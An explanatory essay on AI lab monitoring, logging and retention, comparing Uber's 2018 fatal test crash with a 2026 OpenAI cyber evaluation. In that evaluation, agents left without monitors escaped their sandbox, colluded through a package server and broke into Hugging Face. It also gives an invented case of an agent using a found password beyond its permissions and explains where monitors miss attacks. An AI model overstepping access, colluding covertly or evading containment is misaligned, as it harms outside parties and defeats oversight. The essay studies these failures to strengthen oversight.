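# Monitoring and record-keeping inside AI labs, and what happens when developers go without them

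## What AI labs record about their own systems, and why it matters

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep records of what those systems do, and some run software over the records to look for signs of trouble. Aircraft flight recorders are an older example of this kind of record-keeping. Nearly all of the records are dull and nobody will ever look at most of them, but they become useful after something has gone wrong.

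An AI company largely decides for itself what to record, how much of the record anyone reads and when to delete it. It can leave recording off, or turn it off for an afternoon to speed up a test. The reasons can be ordinary, such as money, speed, privacy or a forgotten setting, but the consequences sometimes fall on people outside the company. Regulators and courts have faced the same problem with test cars and nuclear sites.

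The vocabulary is easiest to pick up from an example. The day that follows is invented, and so are its numbers.

### One day of an agent's work

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This often happens before a public release, or without one. For example, a researcher at an AI lab might ask an unreleased agent to find out why a training job keeps crashing. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as code, files and networks, so it can open the error files, change a line of code and start the job again.

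A log is a record, made at the time, of what a system or person did. Suppose an AI agent is repairing a job for a researcher, and a log records the time, account and file for every command. The agent reaches a folder it has no permission to open, finds a password that an engineer left in another file, and uses it to continue the repair. The job soon runs and the researcher is happy, but she would not have agreed to the use of the password if anyone had asked her. This is a minor case of misalignment, which is behaviour by an AI system that goes against what its developers or users intended.

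The log records the use of the password, but the entry looks just like one the engineer could have produced herself during normal work. To find out what happened, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of one AI run, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Just above the command in the transcript, the agent had written about the closed folder and the password that would open it.

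That evening a monitor goes through the day's transcripts, flags the password and queues the run for a human reviewer. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads logs or transcripts and flags unwanted behaviour. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes much the same arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper calls it offline monitoring because the review comes after the agent has acted. The lab could instead have built its monitor to stop the agent at 10:43. A monitor is one kind of sentinel system, which is any automatic system that raises an alarm or intervenes when it detects danger. The automatic brake in a car is another.

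Meanwhile, another team runs an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The team gives the same model 100 hacking puzzles in a closed-off part of the network. These runs write transcripts to disk, but nobody has connected the monitor to that part of the network. If agents at the lab do 1,000 runs that day, the monitor captures 900 of them. Its coverage, the share of activity that a monitor or camera captures, is 90 percent, but the runs it misses are the ones in which the model was practising break-ins.

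The lab also has people read a random sample of transcripts, in case the monitor misses things. They read 50 of the 1,000, so the sampling rate (the share of recorded activity picked out for review) is 5 percent. A single bad run has a one in twenty chance of being read, so the readers will probably miss misbehavior that happens only once. If the model misbehaves in *k* runs, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is roughly 1 − 0.95^*k*, which passes one half only at *k* = 14. The readers will probably discover repeated misbehavior eventually.

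Finally, retention is how long the lab keeps a record before deleting it, which in this case is thirty days. If the engineer notices in week six that somebody used her password, the lab will already have deleted the transcript that would have explained it.

### Five ways for oversight to go missing

Things can go wrong at several points in that day, and each leaves an investigator with different evidence.

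The lab never switched on the monitor for its hacking evaluation, and possibly nobody decided to leave it off. Engineers had built the monitor for the coding tool, but the evaluation team used a different tool, and nobody was clearly responsible for the gap.

Switching off a monitor is different, since it means somebody disabled a working system, maybe because false alarms kept interrupting people or the monitor interfered with a test. The decision was made on a particular date, usually for a reason that seemed sensible at the time.

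A lab can also apply its oversight to only a small sample. This failure is the hardest to see from outside, because a lab can truthfully say "our staff review transcripts" whether they review 5 percent or 0.05 percent of them.

A lab may also record a problem and fail to act on it. For example, a monitor might flag the use of a borrowed password, but the entry could sit unread in a queue for three weeks. In one sense the company knew about the problem, though lawyers could dispute whether a company knows what is in its unread files.

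Finally, a lab can delete the record, either on the ordinary thirty-day schedule or because somebody wanted it gone. The two are very different morally, but the record is lost either way, and the deletion may also destroy the evidence of why it happened.

A lab can repair most lapses in monitoring as long as the transcripts survive. If it discovers in October that its monitor was off in September, it can run the monitor over September's transcripts. That will be too late to prevent anything, but the lab will find out what happened. It can't do this if the transcripts were deleted or never recorded, so even people who expect little from monitors have a reason to care about plain record-keeping.

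### The argument for protecting the records

Why should any of this concern people who do not work at an AI lab? The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The strongest models run inside the company first, with wide access to its systems.
2. People outside learn only what the company records and discloses.
3. Some harms can be reconstructed only from records made at the time.
4. The people whom the records would inconvenience control them.

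Therefore the records need protection from those they cover.

Models run inside a company before release almost by definition, since the company cannot sell them until they work. In spring 2025, Stix and colleagues collected the public evidence on how long this period lasts, which they call limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues attribute to caution. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues also predict that companies will keep some of their best models in-house for good. This is less certain than the claim that models run internally first, because it is a forecast based on incentives. A system that can do the work of AI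 researchers may earn more by doing that work than by serving customers, and hiding a lead keeps competitors from using it.

The primer had even less evidence about wide access, and it acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what internal systems could access. It reasoned instead from what the work requires. A model that helps to train its successor needs the company's code and a great deal of computing power, and unless someone restricts it, it may also be able to alter its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the mechanisms that oversee it. Some information has since become public. A July 2026 Transformer article, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, reports that Anthropic says its model Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's internal code, and that OpenAI disclosed a hundredfold rise over six months in the share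 of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code. Both figures come from the companies. They do not establish what permissions any particular agent has, but writing most of a company's code would be hard without access to its code base.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) that testing AI models in-house differs from the normal in-house testing of prototypes, which nobody expects the public to oversee in every case. A car maker can drive a badly built prototype around its campus all day without harming any pedestrian in town. Adler thinks AI companies are more like biology labs that test new pathogens. Such a lab has to monitor conditions like air pressure constantly, because otherwise the pathogen may leak out. An AI model might also get out, for example through the security code it helps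 to write.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the pathogen analogy did not fit the argument very well and that a test plane would be closer, since someone must eventually build and fly the plane, which can then damage whatever is below. Adler answered that he had not thought a test flight comparable in casualties, and that he also wanted to convey a breach that nobody can undo. By July 2026 he seems to have adopted the plane comparison, telling Transformer that the danger was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. He had an example by then, because OpenAI's models had just broken out of a cyber evaluation that the company ran without behaviour monitors, and into a database at another company, Hugging Face.

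The objection still holds for products whose damage stays inside the company, and much internal AI use is like that. For example, a model with no tools might help an employee phrase an email. The case for oversight is about agents with network connections and access to important code.

The second premise is slightly overstated, because outsiders learn some things when victims notice break-ins or employees talk to journalists. But the company mostly controls the timing. By Transformer's count, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose one incident with an unreleased model, and during that time it publicly celebrated the model's mathematics. The law does not reliably solve this problem, because rules with an unclear scope let some internal systems escape regulation, as Kwon and Casper (2026) argue.

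The third premise, on reconstruction, is limited to "some" cases because an attack on another company leaves traces on that company's machines. Quieter harms leave no traces elsewhere. Transformer describes a model that alters a few numbers in an experiment, hides an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards a dead end. In research nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a wrong one does not stand out. The altered code may still be there a year later, but it does not show which agent changed it, on whose instruction, or what reasoning came before the change. Running the model again will not recover this information, because the model may well produce different text and the files around it will have changed.

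The fourth premise does not assume bad intent. The company whose agent misbehaved also pays for the storage, sets the retention period and employs the people who would have to read the transcripts. A transcript of a bad run can delay a launch or turn up in a lawsuit. An honest manager can choose a short retention period just to save money, and the company is spared embarrassment as well. The premise also applies to the model if it has permission to change the systems that record it.

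Protecting records means, at the least, that an agent should not be able to edit its own log and an engineer should not be able to delete the transcript of her own mistake. It probably also means keeping a copy with people who do not answer to the managers concerned. The records do not have to be published. A complete log of a lab's work is full of trade secrets and would attract thieves, and Stix and colleagues themselves would give the general public only high-level information, partly to avoid intensifying the race between companies.

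### Logging everything, and who should read it

Adler proposes that, at a minimum, companies should log all internal use of their frontier models (the most capable ones), analyse the logs afterwards for signs that a model is deceiving its users, and follow up on anything that looks worrying. His stronger proposal, which he expects to become necessary soon, is to surround every internal use with control systems that can step in immediately in the most urgent cases.

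Logging every run matters because no evaluation goes unrecorded, and the lab can reread old runs when it learns what to look for. Following up on the logs is the easiest step to skip. Adler defines monitoring as logging, analysis and enforcement together, so by that definition a lab that keeps perfect logs but never reviews them is not monitoring.

Adler's account of the industry is now partly out of date. He wrote in 2025, after reviewing public materials, that AI companies seemed to use their own models largely unmonitored, and Stix and colleagues repeated the claim, citing him. Neither he nor they could see inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published accounts of how they monitor internal agents, and GovAI knows of no other company that has. Adler's advice to assume that a company lacks visibility unless it specifically says otherwise therefore still applies to every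 company except those two, where the question is now how good the monitoring is.

Stix and colleagues want an institution around the logs, and they make five recommendations:

- Extend the companies' frontier safety policies, the documents in which they commit themselves to precautions once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, to internal use. Before staff get access, test whether the model is prone to scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.
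- Write internal usage policies on who may use which model, and for what.
- Set up an oversight framework with two new bodies.
- Share test results and safety documents with selected staff and government agencies.
- Draw up disaster plans together with governments.

An internal deployment team runs the tests and applies the restrictions, and an overseeing board then decides whether the company may use the model internally at all. The board's members could be independent experts or, once the model's capabilities begin to affect national security, officials from government agencies. The board could review usage every day and audit who has access, using dashboards, network monitoring and system logs that automatically lock any account that breaks the rules. The paper adds that all of this needs rigorous "bookkeeping" so that someone can later trace what happened. An outside expert could do this,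 or even a resident inspector like those the US nuclear regulator places at power plants.

That list gives record-keeping only one sentence, at the end, though the other measures arguably depend on it. A board that reviews usage every day sees only what the logs contain, so it would miss any agents a team ran outside the logging system. The paper pays more attention to another weakness, which is that an outside board is only as strong as its protection against people who can overrule or dissolve it. It points to the fate of OpenAI's earlier board.

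Some critics will say that this monitoring gives false assurance, because people relax when a company announces that it watches its agents, even if it watches them poorly. GovAI's account of Anthropic and OpenAI supports this worry. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard what the monitors flagged. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

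Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a monitor covers 90 percent of runs and flags 80 percent of the attacks in them. Later filters keep 70 percent of those flags, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of the attacks that reach them. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all attacks that reviewers recognise, which is about 45 percent. The company could accurately report that its monitor flags 80 percent of the attacks it sees, but that figure would leave out the attacks missed at the other stages.

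GovAI proposes that companies publish four figures: what fraction of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, what fraction of synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, what fraction the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the percentages wouldn't show how well the monitoring catches real attacks. Models may also try to disable their own oversight, as they did in some of the experiments that Stix and colleagues cite.

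Critics are right to object to monitors whose performance no outsider can check, but they have a weaker case against the logs. A bad monitor does limited lasting damage if the transcripts it reviewed are good, because a better monitor can review them again later.

### Misuse by people inside

The agent in the invented day did something nobody wanted. A lab also has to worry about a model that does what its user wants when the user wants something terrible.

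Employees can have access to versions of a model that the public never gets. For research, labs use what they call helpful-only models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Transformer gives the example of a malicious insider who strips a model of its safety filters and has it run a massive cyberattack, or who uses a well-behaved model to pass its own weights to a foreign government. Stix and colleagues consider subtler methods. Many AI products have a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every user's message. An employee who can set it freely could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. One who can tamper with training data might build the same loyalty into later models. The primer's most restricted hypothetical case is a model that only the chief executive can access.

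The largest version of this worry is that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen because AI systems could do work for which earlier plotters needed the cooperation of many other people. Stix and colleagues share the concern and call for "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model is able and inclined to help with a coup. These arguments are about future systems, but even someone who doubts the scale of the scenario can accept that logs need protection from insiders. Staff read the logs when an agent misbehaves, but when an insider misbehaves, the logs record the staff's own actions, and a more senior insider is more likely to be able to change how long they are kept. Logging protects against a rogue engineer if her manager holds the records, but protecting against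 the manager's own boss requires someone further removed to hold them. The primer suggests borrowing from the dual-control rules for nuclear weapons, under which no one can act alone, and the same rule could apply to deleting a log.

The documented cases are much smaller than a coup. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI soon published a statement, much of which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that this violated its internal policies, and that whoever did it had circumvented the code review for prompt changes. Code review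 normally requires a colleague to check a change before it goes live. xAI had this safeguard, but one person or a few people could bypass it.

There had been an earlier incident in February 2025, when Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Stix and colleagues note that an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too.

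Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three remedies that xAI promised in May. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that the automatic systems miss. The Decoder (2025) reported within days that the prompts were on GitHub. Their publication is the only one of the three remedies that an outsider can verify by opening a web page. The other two are internal, so the public has to take xAI's word for them or find an employee who will talk.

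The same limit applies to the incident itself. xAI could give the time of the change to within minutes, so presumably some log of prompt changes survived. But Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out that the company did not disclose who was responsible. If the log also recorded an account name, xAI did not release it.

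## Uber's test car in 2018: automatic braking switched off and driver video left unwatched

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, which comes from the factory with an automatic emergency brake. Uber had set that brake to switch off whenever its own software was driving. It had also fitted a camera that filmed the operator in the driver's seat, but investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever watched the footage of the operator involved in the crash.

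The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, spent twenty months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) can describe the last seconds before the collision to the tenth of a second because the car kept excellent logs.

### The last six seconds

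The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, traveling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber's software tracked objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | In the car |
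|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
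| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; braking delay starts |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been and started its prediction again. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue in their lane. For about four seconds, Herzberg walked towards the car's path while the software predicted that she would stay still or move along the road beside the car.

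The delay at 1.2 seconds was a deliberate feature that Uber called "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited for one second. In that time it could check that the hazard was real, or the operator could take over, though no alarm prompted her to. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

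Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. With 1.2 seconds left, the software could no longer stop the car within its braking limits, so it would have immediately sounded the alarm and begun the gentle slowdown. Even if Uber had allowed hard braking to soften the impact, the software limited how quickly braking could build up. At that limit, 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car would have hit her before then. An alarm one second earlier might, however, have given the operator time to swerve.

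She had not been watching the road. She had placed her phone low in the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards that spot for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her note unusual events. However, the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

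The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

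### The brake that Uber switched off

Volvo's City Safety system included a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops the car if the driver does not react. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's software took over. Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car up this way.

Fortune (2018) reported in May, from the board's preliminary findings, that Uber disabled the braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the final report, Volvo and Uber both told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. They also said that the car's brake module could not decide which command took priority if both systems tried to brake.

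Volvo later simulated what its warning and braking system would have done. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways to allow for uncertainty about her movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver didn't react, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 simulations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

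These results deserve some caution because Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The figures also look a little too favorable given the system's stated limits. It could detect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and slow the car by at most 28 mph. Uber's car was doing 43 or 44 mph, so the maximum reduction would have left it going about 15 mph.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 Volvo XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The exact odds are uncertain, but Herzberg would very probably have had a better chance of surviving with Volvo's automatic braking on.

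### Was the engineering reason good enough?

Preventing interference between systems is a legitimate reason to disable a safeguard. If two computers control the same brakes without coordinating, the car may brake hard for no reason in front of other traffic. Uber had some reason to worry about this. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed a sudden stop.

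But a conflict over brake commands doesn't explain why Uber also switched off the warning sound, which sends nothing to the brakes. Radar interference could have affected the warning too, but Uber was later able to fix that. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. Volvo's functions then stayed on while Uber's software drove. The conflict was real but solvable, and Uber had put cars on public roads before solving it.

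A developer that switches off a safety system has to replace it, even if testing could never start without some problems left unsolved. Uber's replacement was weaker than Volvo's original in some respects. Its software would brake at no more than 0.71 g (about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity), although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid. The NTSB accepted that Uber was responding to "technical complexities" but found that disabling Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities had increased the risk.

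Uber's main substitute was the human operator. This was a poor choice for a backup that had to work within a second or two, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Psychologists call this problem automation complacency, and it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. That does not excuse watching a television show, but a company that relies on its operators' attention should expect some of them to lose focus.

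### One operator and a camera

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this let it run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training in the note-taking role and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

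The second person had taken notes, but she might also have spotted a pedestrian or told the driver to put her phone away. Working alone, the driver also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

That left the inward-facing camera. Uber said that managers checked its video at random to see whether operators were following company policy, which banned phones. It added that these checks were infrequent and usually happened only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber had close to full coverage of its drivers, but it kept records only of the checks that found something, so it could not document its sampling rate, meaning how often the checks took place.

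Uber checked the driver video only occasionally, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although phone use while operating a vehicle was supposed to lead to dismissal. Finding that many with so few checks should have suggested to managers that there were more.

Uber had also just started putting operators in the cars alone, which made reports less likely, because a colleague in the next seat was the person most likely to notice a driver using a phone. No one ever reported the Tempe operator, and her supervisor did not mention reviewing any video of her. She had received a reward for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

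A little random review might well have been enough. A manager who checked five random moments of the fatal trip while the car was moving would have had roughly an 87 percent chance of seeing the operator looking down in at least one (1 − 0.66⁵). A single downward glance proves little, since operators had to use the tablet and the phone was outside the camera's view. But a manager who then watched a few more minutes would have had trouble explaining a 26.5-second downward gaze. The calculation covers only one trip, and nobody has established how the operator behaved on earlier shifts.

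Uber's staff regularly reviewed recordings from the eleven cameras that served the driving software, because that footage helped them develop it, so cost can't fully explain why the driver video went unwatched. Footage of the drivers didn't help develop the software, and the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager responsible for requesting it. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, covered that role as an extra duty.

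### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing that December, but only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in every car.

Uber had rewritten the software to expect people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It had also removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the maximum rate at which braking could build up, and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. This somewhat weakens the original justification for it, though a car at 25 mph has more time to identify what is ahead than one at 45. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a September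 2018 version of the software classified Herzberg correctly and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to avoid her.

A new camera system replaced the occasional checks on operators. If an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Managers might have consulted the earlier recordings after a drive, but the new system could interrupt the behaviour while it was happening. Uber also created a safety department independent of the development team and gave every employee a way to request a halt to testing. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems. Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years to put in place.

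Uber did not breach any federal vehicle standard by switching off Volvo's functions, because no standard required them. Arizona did not require an application or a safety plan if a person sat in the test car, and it had not changed this when the board finished its work in November 2019.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, now requires manufacturers and operators named in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A third amended version of the order took effect in June 2025. In its 2026 notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, the agency asked for approval to reinstate this data collection for three years. That July, it was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles must behave on the road, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails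 for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

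## OpenAI's cyber evaluation in July 2026, run without behaviour monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for the test. It had software that could read the agents' reasoning and raise an alarm, but was not running it. Because the environment was closed, the test should have posed almost no risk to outsiders, unlike Uber's decision to disable its car's emergency brake on public roads.

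### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. Each one gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. Companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it will need. A model that refused to hack would score zero, and the company would not learn what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

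OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it disabled certain safeguards so that the results would "reflect a model's true capabilities". The agents ran without the classifiers that stop OpenAI's public models from pursuing dangerous hacking, without the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models themselves had "reduced cyber refusals".

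Without those protections, OpenAI relied mainly on containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and could install software only through an internal package server. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release caused most of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, caused fewer.

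Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, the agents used riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they used the package server as a message board and began to help each other cheat. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

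### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's invitation.

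The dates below come from OpenAI's two August accounts, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response remain unaware of the board's existence into July |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
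| 5 July | After the package server crashes, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | Staff take the server offline, save its storage and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system; OpenAI reports no alert | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI reports no alert | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
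| 17 July | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin to stop ExploitGym at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI links the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

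The evaluation had three failures, each of which needs a different fix: no monitor read the transcripts, staff judged an alert harmless, and OpenAI learned of the break-in only after the victim had announced it.

### Had OpenAI switched the monitors off?

OpenAI's documents suggest that it had never extended its misalignment monitors to this work. These monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before and between its actions. Before the incident, OpenAI used them on many of its most advanced training runs and on a "significant majority" of the work of its internal coding agents, but it wrote that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to the technical report, the monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads".

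The July statement makes the decision sound more deliberate. OpenAI wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the evaluation was meant to test cyber vulnerabilities. It had described those safeguards in another post that week, about models that work alone for hours or days. In that post, OpenAI argued that checking single actions is no longer enough to track what such a model is trying to do over a whole run. The safeguards it left off may therefore have included some form of monitoring.

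The two accounts can both be true. OpenAI certainly chose to run the evaluation without classifiers and the other blocks. But neither the July statement nor the August accounts describe anyone turning off a chain-of-thought monitor that had been running on ExploitGym, and the August explanation is about where the company had directed its efforts. Most likely, the monitors had never covered this kind of evaluation. It is still unclear whether anyone proposed extending them and was turned down.

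The remedy depends on whether a monitor was switched off or never connected. If somebody had switched it off, OpenAI could require a second person's approval before anyone did so again. That rule would not have helped with ExploitGym, which had no monitoring even though coverage of coding agents was high. To find such gaps, a company needs a list of every place where its models run with tools, and someone has to check the list against the monitoring system.

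The transcripts would not have been hard to interpret. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Some other agents recognised what was happening on the message board and declined to take part. A monitor reading either kind of transcript would have had good reason to call a human.

### The alert that staff judged harmless

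OpenAI did have a security tool monitoring its research network. This tool is also a sentinel system, but it looks for suspicious network activity and does not read an agent's reasoning. On 27 June it detected the kind of scan an intruder uses to find a way in.

The investigators traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package server to leave messages for one another and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

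OpenAI does not explain the responders' reasoning, but the alert's source seems to have reassured them. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a scan from it would look like an agent doing its assigned work. No outside company had reported any damage, and staff had reason to expect the sandbox to hold. But the alert's content should have worried them, because OpenAI had designed the test so that agents could neither talk to each other nor move around the network, and by then the responders knew that agents were doing both.

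It is uncertain whether stopping the run on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI found a much more serious problem, took the server offline and closed the route that the agents had used to gain control. It repaired the server and resumed the same kind of cyber evaluation two days later, but agents found another route and were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. A pause in June would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to discover that its agents were persistently trying to get out.

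Part of the problem was that information did not spread within OpenAI. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June, yet OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders handling the July incident. The company acknowledged that it first understood the Hugging Face incident "primarily as a security issue" and only later came to see misaligned behaviour as the cause. People who treat an incident as a security problem will look for the vulnerability in the server, but may not ask why hundreds of agents were trying to find one.

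OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

### Hugging Face spoke first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own servers, stopped it and told the public on 16 July. At that point, OpenAI responded only by asking, as a customer, whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

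In its July statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. This is accurate for 19 July, but that alert came from a security tool that detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the agents had attacked. According to the technical report, those attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken considerably longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

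Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help.

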